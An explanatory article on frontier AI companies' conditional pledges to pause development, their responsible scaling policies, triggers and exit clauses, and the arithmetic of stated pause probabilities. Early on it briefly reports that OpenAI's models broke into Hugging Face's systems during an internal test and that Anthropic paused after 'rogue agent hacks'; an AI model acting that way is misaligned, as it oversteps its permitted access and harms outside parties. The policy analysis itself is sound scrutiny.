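# Conditional pledges to pause AI development and stated probabilities of pausing

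## Two kinds of statement about a future pause

In debates about artificial intelligence, a pause is a frontier developer's decision to stop or delay training or deploying more capable models for safety reasons. Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. A developer can promise to pause under a certain condition ("We will pause if our models cross this threshold") or estimate how likely it is to pause ("There is a thirty percent chance that we will pause").

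A conditional pledge is a commitment to pause if a named event, the trigger, occurs. Writers on AI policy call this an if-then commitment. A stated probability of pausing is a forecast, and a slightly odd one, because the forecaster also makes the decision. Neither is a stronger or weaker version of the other, though both sound like information about how careful the company is. A company can sincerely pledge to pause and still have only a one percent chance of doing so because the trigger is unlikely, while a company that has pledged nothing may think a pause quite likely. To compare the two statements, a reader needs to know what would stop, what would count as a trigger, and what it means to put a probability on one's own conduct.

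### What a company might pause

"Pause" can refer to halting any of the stages of developing and releasing a large model, and a company can halt one while the others continue. The first stage is pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to maximise some reward. The company may then use the model internally and later sell access to the public.

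In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Yet that same summer, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

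Anthropic later put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "delayed" the work, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, told readers of the forum LessWrong that it was "paused". Both terms fit the definition above, which excludes a mere slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

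Some people use the word far more broadly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise conditional pledges and now works at Anthropic, described in *We're Not Ready* (2023) the pause he would want if everyone shared his view of the risks. Governments would halt all general improvement of AI capabilities worldwide, along with the manufacture of the chips most useful for large training runs and research that makes training more efficient. No single company could deliver that, because a company can speak only for its own activities. Even a single company's pause could mean anything from holding back one product for a fortnight to shutting down all training for two years, so a useful statement about a pause has to specify which activity stops and for how long.

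### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company judges that a model needs stronger protection than earlier models. The safeguards are the security and misuse protections that the company's policy requires at that level. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Others stop users from jailbreaking the model, which means using prompts to get around its restrictions.

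Karnofsky gave two simplified examples in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If an AI could help a random person make a bioweapon, the company would try to ensure that nobody could easily jailbreak it. If an AI could do AI research on its own, the company would have to make a strong public argument that it had contained the risk of the system seeking power against its makers' wishes. If the company couldn't make that argument, it would hope to pause development and deployment until it could.

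In both examples, the dangerous ability triggers a pause only if the safeguard is missing. The shorthand "We will pause if our models cross this threshold" leaves out that condition. Older versions of Anthropic's policy worked this way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (a commitment it gave up in a February 2026 rewrite). A company that finishes its safeguards early can therefore cross every threshold on its list and keep its pledge without ever pausing.

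### Credences, conditional and unconditional

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone with a 30 percent credence that it will rain tomorrow expects a dry day but would not be very surprised by rain.

Suppose a couple planning a wedding dinner in a garden tell their guests, "If it rains, we will move indoors." A guest who trusts them will put the probability of an indoor dinner, given rain, at close to 100 percent. This is a conditional probability because it concerns only the evenings when it rains. The unconditional probability of an indoor dinner also takes into account the chance that it stays dry, and the chance that the couple move indoors for some other reason, such as wasps. It could be 15 percent in a dry July and 60 percent in a wet October, even though the couple are equally determined to move if it rains.

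Rain stands for the trigger, and the trigger probability, *t*, is the chance that the trigger occurs by a given date. The couple's determination stands for resolve, *r*, the chance that the company pauses if the trigger occurs. The wasps stand for an untriggered pause, and *q* is the chance that the company pauses if the trigger does not occur. The unconditional probability of pausing, *p*, is the thirty percent in the company's forecast, and it depends on *t*, *r* and *q*. A pledge concerns only *r*, so a listener learns nothing from it about whether the trigger is likely.

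But a pledge is more than a high value of *r*. The couple promised to move the tables, rather than reporting that they were 95 percent sure they would, so a guest who ends up eating in the rain has grounds for complaint. If they had said only that there was a 15 percent chance of dinner indoors, the guest could call them poor hosts but could not accuse them of breaking a promise.

### Where conditional pledges came from

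The idea took shape in 2023, when Karnofsky was working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He told 80,000 Hours that he and the researcher Paul Christiano talked with staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They had noticed that AI companies wanted to look responsible and might accept voluntary commitments, so they tried to find some that would do good and that companies might adopt. METR, then called ARC Evals, published the proposal that September under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic took the same name for its own voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023 and lists eight revisions by July 2026.

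METR's proposal already contained an exit clause. Even after the trigger had occurred, a company could proceed if competitors were going ahead with models just as capable and just as poorly protected, provided it was open about what it was doing. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he and METR never meant the policies to depend on one company stopping alone. They hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards sooner and give regulators a prototype. Many readers took the policies as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did, and Karnofsky conceded that the subtlety "did get lost in the noise".

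The argument for making pledges conditional was largely about coalitions. In October 2023 Karnofsky wrote that if the decision were his, the world would pause at once. He also saw that few people would agree. Some thought the dangers far-fetched. Others thought them real but expected research to deal with them in time, and others again cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. All of them, he argued, could still accept that a company should pause under certain conditions, and so a much broader consensus was possible around conditional pausing than around what he called immediate, or unconditional, pausing. (His "unconditional" describes a pause that starts now, whatever the evidence. It has nothing to do with the unconditional probability *p*.)

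This helps to explain why the field settled on pledges rather than forecasts. Two people can sign the same if-then commitment while disagreeing wildly about *t*. A sceptic expects the trigger never to occur and so sees no harm in signing, while a worried person expects it within a few years. The same two people would disagree if asked to endorse a single probability of pausing. However, a broad coalition behind a pledge may be evidence of very little, since some of its members joined because they never expected to have to pause.

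In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the public campaign for a pause but complained that it lacked a coherent policy, and offered responsible scaling policies as a concrete proposal.

Governments soon adopted this form of pledge. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate protection, and to publish a framework explaining how it would respond. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Later that year, in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky gave such pledges their general name, "if-then commitments". Under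 his formula, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Neither the Seoul text nor Karnofsky's formula includes an estimate of how likely a delay is.

### The missing numbers

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer, and no senior employee of one, appears to have published a probability that their own company will pause. Some of these employees have published probabilities for other AI outcomes. Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 percent, as Nolan reported. Karnofsky's 2023 essay put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the trajectory of the time.

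Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds of roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, and 30 percent by 2027, that an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave the 2028 figure as 60 percent or more. A company might well choose this event as a trigger, so Clark's odds are close to a published value of *t*. They don't give a value for *r*. The 30 percent matches the figure in the forecast at the head of this section only by coincidence, because Clark was forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, and a company could respond to that by stopping or by speeding up.

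The same circle of people use words rather than numbers to describe what their own companies would do. When 80,000 Hours collected questions for Karnofsky, the most popular by a wide margin was at what capability threshold Anthropic would halt. Speaking for himself and not for the company, he named no threshold, but said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could be sure of either condition, the decision would depend on whether an announcement would move governments and rivals or merely make them laugh. That criterion can't be written as a test score, and he did not give a probability for it, though he could have.

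Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that "we may have to pace" AI development, in a podcast remark reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed AI could be built safely. He added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a conditional pledge triggered by a change in the company's own beliefs, but Amodei gave no probability of that change. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind do not seem to have published a probability for their company either.

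The thirty percent is therefore a constructed example. The closest real examples come from outsiders. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. On a related question, forecasters in autumn 2025 gave a 0.1 percent chance that any of them would announce, before 2026, a pause on all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

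A market on Manifold, where people bet play money, matches the example more closely. It grew out of an argument on LessWrong in October 2023. Some people saw a reasonable chance that the security commitments in Anthropic's policy would force the company to pause, while others thought Anthropic could work through its checklist and carry on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, opened *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments … cause them to pause scaling*, a market on whether there would be a delay of a month or more. He and Hubinger were the judges, with five named people as backup if they disagreed. The question specifies an activity, a minimum length and a cause, which is more than most talk of pausing does. Traders still found gaps. One asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. Another feared a token pause of a month or two, and put the chance of one long enough to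 solve the underlying problems at about 5 percent.

The market price was about 35 percent in the early days, then fell to 21 percent and later to 11 percent. These are guesses by people who could neither see Anthropic's plans nor decide them, so they are a poor substitute for a number from the company itself. But they show how much a listener would still have to guess if the company gave one. The fall could mean that traders had lost faith in Anthropic's willingness to stop, or that they had concluded its security team would finish in time, which would be good news. A pledge separates the company's willingness to pause from the chance that anything will call for a pause, but it gives no odds on either. It is therefore unclear which kind of statement tells a listener more about what the company will do.

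The other question is which of the two statements a company can be held to if the date passes and it has kept training. If it had forecast a thirty percent chance of pausing, it has only done what it said was more likely. But if it had pledged to pause and the trigger occurred, it has broken its word, unless the wording of the pledge allowed it to continue.

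## What a conditional pledge commits a company to

For most of the time a conditional pledge stands, its trigger has not occurred and the company continues developing AI as usual. Whether the company is keeping its promise during that time depends on how one reads "if" in the pledge.

### Two readings of "if"

In his 1959 paper "Truth", the British philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished a conditional bet from a bet that a conditional statement is true. Suppose a guest at the garden wedding bets £10 that if it rains, the couple will move dinner indoors, and the evening stays dry. If this was a conditional bet, it is off and nobody pays. But the guest might have bet that the whole statement "if it rains, the couple will move indoors" is true. In elementary logic, such a statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so it amounts to "either it stays dry or the couple move indoors".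 On that reading, the guest wins £10 on a dry evening, whatever the couple would have done in the rain.

A pledge to pause if a trigger occurs can be read in two ways. It may be a conditional promise, which creates an obligation only once the trigger occurs, so the company can neither keep nor break it before then. Or it may be a promise to make the conditional "if the trigger occurs, we pause" true. This obliges the company from the first day never to continue development after the trigger has occurred, which it can do either by pausing at the right moment or by preventing the trigger.

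| What happens | Conditional promise | Promise to make the conditional true |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger occurs, company pauses | Kept | Kept |
| Trigger occurs, company carries on | Broken | Broken |
| No trigger, company pauses anyway | Neither kept nor broken | Kept |
| No trigger, company carries on | Neither kept nor broken | Kept |

Suppose the trigger probability *t* is 10 percent and the company's resolve *r* is only 50 percent. A bet on the conditional loses only if the trigger occurs and the company doesn't pause. The chance of that is *t* × (1 − *r*), or 5 percent, so the bet wins 95 percent of the time. A conditional bet stands only if the trigger occurs, and then it wins half the time. On the second reading, a company with weak resolve is therefore very likely to keep its promise. It can also raise that probability by lowering *t*, without becoming any more willing to pause. If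 *t* falls to 2 percent, the company will keep its promise with 99 percent probability, and with 98 percent probability even if it has no intention of ever pausing.

Companies have used both forms. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards were in place. That is a promise to make a conditional true, and Anthropic could keep it by never building such a model. "We will pause if our models cross this threshold" is more naturally read as a conditional promise. A company that has never reached its threshold can fairly say it hasn't broken that promise, but that is no evidence that it would pause.

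### Avoiding the trigger

The couple can't control the rain, but a company has a good deal of control over whether its condition is met. Its pledge is more like that of a man who drives to a party after promising his wife that he'll take a taxi home if he's over the alcohol limit. He can drink only water, which she would welcome. He can also refuse a breathalyser test, decide that the limit doesn't really apply to short journeys, or drink a strong coffee and declare himself fit to drive.

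A company can honestly avoid triggering its pledge to pause by finishing its safeguards early, as Karnofsky and METR hoped, or by not building the dangerous model. It can also avoid triggering the pledge dishonestly, by skipping the test that would reveal a dangerous ability, rewriting the threshold as a model approaches it, or declaring weak safeguards adequate. The dishonest methods are usually easier. On the second reading, all of these methods count as keeping the promise. On the first reading, none of them do, but the company can still use them to avoid ever having to pause. To distinguish the honest methods from the dishonest ones, a listener has to ask whether the company removed the danger or only the evidence of it.

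Whether a company can avoid triggering its pledge by skipping a test depends on what the trigger is. If the trigger is a fact about the model, such as its ability to help a novice make a bioweapon, a company that skips the test may break its pledge without knowing it. If the trigger is the company's own finding, skipping the test prevents the trigger from being met. Anthropic's most important threshold is of this second type. Under its current policy, the threshold counts as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold.

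A company acting in good faith can still miss a trigger. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its share offering, that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A pledge therefore also needs a promise to keep checking whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to analysing any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

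### Who judges the trigger

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with policies of this general kind. Anthropic's most recent version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its commitments to delay development or deployment apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic can reach that conclusion if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

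The second route requires the pace to be double a baseline. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), the baseline was the pace the company would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to research. In July Anthropic added another baseline, the fastest extended progress it had observed without such a contribution, and the pace must now be double each. The April version also required only that continued progress "could lead to" even greater acceleration, whereas since July this has had to seem likely.

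Both changes make the trigger harder to reach. Suppose the easy improvements run out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI tools restore the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April baseline, but no faster than before, which doesn't meet the July one. Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and that a steady pace did not show this. The argument is sensible, but a company trying to avoid its trigger might also make it.

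Later events count against the cynical interpretation. Zinner reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The July rewording delayed that finding by at most about four months, if at all.

The episode also shows how much depends on judgement. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. METR had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the summer's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's private figures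 that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. When the figures are that close, the answer depends on measurement choices that nobody fixed in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an older version of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

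Allowing expectations to count makes the trigger difficult to check, especially for outsiders. A finding based on expectations depends on forecasts, and Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published some of its forecasts for future models. A company may have good reasons to keep forecasts from its competitors. Using expectations also has an advantage, because a company that waits for measurements may act too late.

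Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. They must explain their reasoning in the regular risk reports. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must read the private version and publish an opinion of it. That opinion may embarrass the company, but the reviewer can't stop it from going ahead. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

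The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees Anthropic appointed to protect its public mission. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could in principle redefine a threshold without advance public notice.

### What stops, and when it may start again

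The November finding did not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause anything. The company's own plan for crossing the threshold includes ambitious research on security, logs of all critical development activity, which AI systems search for signs of trouble, and regular tests for dangerous tendencies in its models. Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Appendix A contains the promises to delay, each of which depends on the state of the competition as well as on Anthropic's own models.

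The first applies if Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment "as needed" until it has one. This is broader than a promise to hold back a product, because it covers development too. But it does not specify whether Anthropic would stop pretraining, later training or internal use, and "as needed" lets the company decide the extent of the delay.

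The delay can also end without any improvement in safety, because Anthropic is free to resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it stopped when it was nine months ahead. Unless its competitors stopped too, each month of the pause would use up roughly a month of the lead. Well before the nine months were over, Anthropic could decide that the remaining lead was no longer significant and resume with the same safeguards. Ending the delay also requires less proof than starting it. Anthropic is bound only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant.

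Anthropic's second promise applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, as far as it can tell what that is, and will delay until it does. A third promise applies if a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it says explicitly that it will not necessarily delay.

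Suppose two of Anthropic's competitors are a few months from building highly capable models, and one is careful and the other reckless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong protections, so neither promise to delay applies. Yet this is close to the situation in which many people would most want a company to stop. Anthropic left this gap deliberately. It argues in the policy's introduction that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe.

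When Anthropic introduced this approach in February 2026, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". That is nearly right, but Anthropic still promises to stop alone if it is in the lead, which is when stopping alone would set it back least. The value of that promise depends on whether Anthropic would ever conclude that it was clearly ahead.

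OpenAI's commitment depends on how dangerous a system's capabilities are. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and the April 2025 version sets a High and a Critical level. According to The Decoder, OpenAI must secure a High-level system before releasing it, and a Critical-level system also needs safeguards during development. A High finding can therefore delay release while training continues. For Critical capabilities, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the required standard. An internal advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision.

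In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing a replacement and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company had preliminary evidence at the time that an upcoming model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The timing alone doesn't show the motive for the replacement, because a company has the most to gain from redefining a threshold at such a moment but has also just learned a good deal about what the threshold should have been.

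Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also starts from capability thresholds. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a model that reaches a threshold can go on general release only after the company prepares a safety case, which argues that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body approves it. Because this requirement applies to general release, a missing safety case could hold back a product without stopping training or internal use. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the April 2026 update an improvement overall but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

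### Exit clauses

"We will pause if the trigger occurs, unless a rival is ahead" commits a company to the same conduct as "We will pause if the trigger occurs and no rival is ahead." Logically, an exit clause is another condition on the trigger. The choice of wording matters in practice because it tends to determine what a company does when it's unsure whether a rival is ahead.

Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company would stop by default, with an exception for competition. Appendix A reverses that default by letting Anthropic continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors. Companies guard their plans closely, so they are usually unsure about their rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A company in that position would stay paused under METR's rule but could continue under Anthropic's.

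Anthropic's policy retains part of METR's demand for openness. If the company finds that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers pose the danger anyway, it must discuss the competition in its risk report and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements make the argument somewhat harder to use, but nobody outside the company can block it.

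Under OpenAI's exit clause, "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can see such a release, whereas Anthropic has to predict what its competitors will soon develop. The clause allows but does not require OpenAI to loosen its requirements, and it does not let the company drop them altogether. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

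The Decoder summarised a further condition as a requirement that overall risk must not increase. How often OpenAI could use its exit clause depends on how it measures that increase. A second dangerous system usually adds some risk, because it gives attackers another tool and another set of defences to probe, so on a strict reading OpenAI could rarely use the clause. It could use it quite often if it reasoned that the rival had already made the dangerous ability available to everyone.

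According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This could be a reason to include an exit clause in a pledge, but it doesn't by itself release the company from any commitment.

### "We would strongly consider pausing"

Before listing its commitments in Appendix A, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases the list doesn't cover. The sentence first appeared in version 3.1 and remains in version 3.4. It sounds like a weaker pledge than the listed commitments, though it covers more cases.

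Anthropic's promise to consider a pause is not a conditional pledge to pause under the previous section's definition. It has no specific trigger, since it applies to "cases not covered below", which include every situation outside the listed scenarios, and it commits Anthropic only to consideration. If the man on his way to the party had said he would strongly consider a taxi, he could think hard about it for ten minutes, drive home drunk and still have kept his word. Anthropic would break its promise only if it gave a pause no serious thought, and an outsider would have trouble finding that out. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which reveals some of its thinking, but it doesn't have to record whether anyone proposed a pause or why the others said no.

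On its policy page, Anthropic described the added sentence more modestly than its wording suggests, as a clarification that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Even a company with no policy has that freedom, but the clarification still has some use because readers might otherwise have assumed that Anthropic would pause only in the listed scenarios.

A listener can learn something from the sentence about *q*, the chance of a pause without a trigger. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run in November 2026 seems to have been such a pause, because Amodei presented the company's actions that month as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he was proposing. Someone who read "strongly consider" as a hint that Anthropic might pause outside its formal commitments would have been right. But if the company had trained the model on schedule,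 it would not have broken any promise in that sentence.

### "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"

Unlike the previous sentence, Amodei's remark includes both a condition and an action, and "would stop" is much firmer than "would strongly consider". Unlike Appendix A, it has no exit clause for rivals. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would stop even if China carried on. This is surprising, since in the same sentence Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. One could defend stopping anyway by arguing that if nobody can build AI safely, there is little point in being the first to build it.

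The condition is narrower than it looks, however, because it would be met only if Anthropic stopped believing that "it is possible to build AI safely". Anthropic's leaders could come to think that the industry was heading for disaster, or that their own next model was too dangerous to train, and the condition would still not be met as long as they believed that somebody could build AI safely with enough time and care.

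It is also unclear whose belief counts. Amodei wrote "we", but the thousands of people in a company don't all change their minds at once. If he lost the belief but the board did not, or the reverse, the sentence gives no way to decide whether the condition was met. "Stop" might mean only ending the training of new models, or it might also mean withdrawing the models that customers already use. A pause would presumably last until the belief returned.

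More basically, the trigger is a state of mind. Every trigger depends on somebody's judgement, as the dispute over the research threshold shows, but for that threshold Anthropic had published criteria, reached a dated finding and let METR examine much of the evidence. It has published no such criteria for losing faith in safe AI. A company can also avoid the trigger without concealing anything if it keeps finding reasons for hope, which people do easily when their work depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position" on whether good practice can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This gives Amodei a motive for holding the belief but doesn't show that it is false or insincere. It suggests that *t* is low for reasons that have little to do with whether AI is safe.

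It is also unclear whether Amodei's remark is a promise. Nearly everyone could truthfully say "If I thought the plane was going to crash, I wouldn't board it", and nobody would take that as a promise. Amodei may only have been describing what any decent person would do. But he was writing as the head of a company with competitors and, by then, prospective shareholders. Such a company might well carry on after its leaders had lost confidence, so some readers will have taken his remark as a commitment.

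If Anthropic concluded in a risk report that the benefits of its models no longer justified the risks, that would be the closest thing to public evidence that the trigger had occurred. Under the current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei have final approval of that report.

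## What a single probability of pausing contains, and what a listener can learn from it

When a company puts a 30 percent chance on pausing, the figure covers futures in which the trigger occurs and the company pauses, and also futures in which it pauses although nothing has triggered its pledge. Whole numbers make the sum easier to follow. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the next two years could go. In 50 of them the trigger occurs, and the company pauses in half of those, or 25. In the other 50 the trigger never occurs, but the company pauses in 5 of them anyway, perhaps after a security breach. Altogether it pauses in 30 futures out of 100. In symbols:

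*p* = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

In this example *t* is 0.5, *r* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1. The formula is the law of total probability, and it holds whatever the company's motives are, provided that all four figures refer to the same date and the same kind of pause. It is hard for a listener to infer *t*, *r* and *q* from the single number the company has given.

### Three companies with the same forecast

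Very different companies can all arrive at 30 percent.

| Company | *t* | *r* | *q* | *p* | Futures out of 100 in which the trigger occurs and there is no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Indifferent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 14 |

The resolute company always pauses when its pledge requires it to, but expects the pledge to require a pause in only 30 futures out of 100. The reluctant company is almost sure to face the trigger, but when it does, it continues development two times out of three. The indifferent company is just as likely to pause without the trigger as with it, so the pledge isn't what leads it to pause.

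The last column is probably what a worried listener most wants to know, and the forecast of 30 percent does not reveal it.

Pauses without a trigger do happen. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training in the summer of 2026. If a pledge's trigger is a capability threshold, a pause after an incident like that counts towards *q*. A company that has many accidents could therefore have a high probability of pausing but very little resolve.

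### How far thirty percent narrows down resolve

A listener who has an estimate of *t* can put limits on *r*, even without knowing anything about *q*. Rearranging the formula gives *r* = (*p* − (1 − *t*) × *q*) / *t*, and *q* must be between 0 and 1.

The limits on *r* can be found by counting 100 equally likely futures, in 30 of which the company pauses. If *t* is 0.30, the trigger also occurs in 30 futures. The company could pause in all of those futures or in none of them, so *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener has learned nothing about resolve. If *t* is 0.50, at most 30 of the 50 triggers can lead to a pause, so *r* is between 0 and 0.60. If *t* is 0.90, only 10 futures have no trigger, so at least 20 of the 30 pauses must follow one. That puts *r* between 20/90, or 0.22, and 30/90, or 0.33.

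It may also be reasonable to assume that the trigger never makes a pause less likely, so *q* is no higher than *r*. Because *p* is a weighted average of the two, *r* must then be at least 0.30.

| *t* | *r* if *q* could be anything | *r* if *q* is no higher than *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The extra assumption is less safe than it looks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that if a frontier company's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event, which would lower *r*. If a model was obviously dangerous but stayed below the threshold, he expected the company to act as though it had crossed, which would raise *q*. With a badly placed threshold, *q* could even exceed *r* when the company is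 behaving sensibly.

When the trigger is unlikely, a listener can learn more about *q* than about *r* from a forecast. At *t* = 0.10, a company with a 30 percent chance of pausing must have a *q* between 0.22 and 0.33, while its *r* could be anything. So the listener learns most about how the company would behave in the more likely situation, which may not be the dangerous one.

### When the forecast changes

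Suppose a company lowers its forecast from 30 to 15 percent. If it started with *t* at 0.50, *r* at 0.60 and *q* at 0, halving either *t* or *r* would produce that drop. Halving *t* might mean that progress had slowed or that the company expected to finish its safeguards in time. Halving *r* would mean that the company had become much less willing to stop. A listener worried about AI should welcome the first change and be alarmed by the second.

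A company can also lower *t* by redefining the trigger, without changing its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a trigger easier or harder to reach, so anyone comparing forecasts from before and after it would need to know which.

The passage of time also lowers *p*. If a company gives a 30 percent chance of pausing within two years, and the risk is spread evenly, then after a year without a pause the chance for the remaining year is about 16 percent. The company could therefore nearly halve its forecast without any change in its plans or resolve.

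The betting market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments … cause them to pause scaling* concerned the company's 2023 commitments. If Anthropic replaced them, the market would resolve to "no" unless the new commitments were stricter, in which case they would count as a continuation of the old ones. A trader convinced that Anthropic would rewrite its policy therefore had a reason to sell, even if he thought the company was quite likely to pause on other grounds.

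### From crossing a threshold to pausing

So far *r* has been a single number, but it depends on more than a company's willingness to stop. For a company to halt a training run after a model crosses a threshold, it must recognise the crossing. Its safeguards must be unfinished, since otherwise it has no reason to pause. The policy must still be in force, the company must not use an exit clause, and its leaders must do what the policy requires.

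The percentages in the next table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the probability given that all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented chance | Crossings, out of 1,000, still on course for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The company recognises the crossing | 80% | 800 |
| Its safeguards are not ready | 70% | 560 |
| The policy is still in force | 70% | 392 |
| The company uses no exit clause | 50% | 196 |
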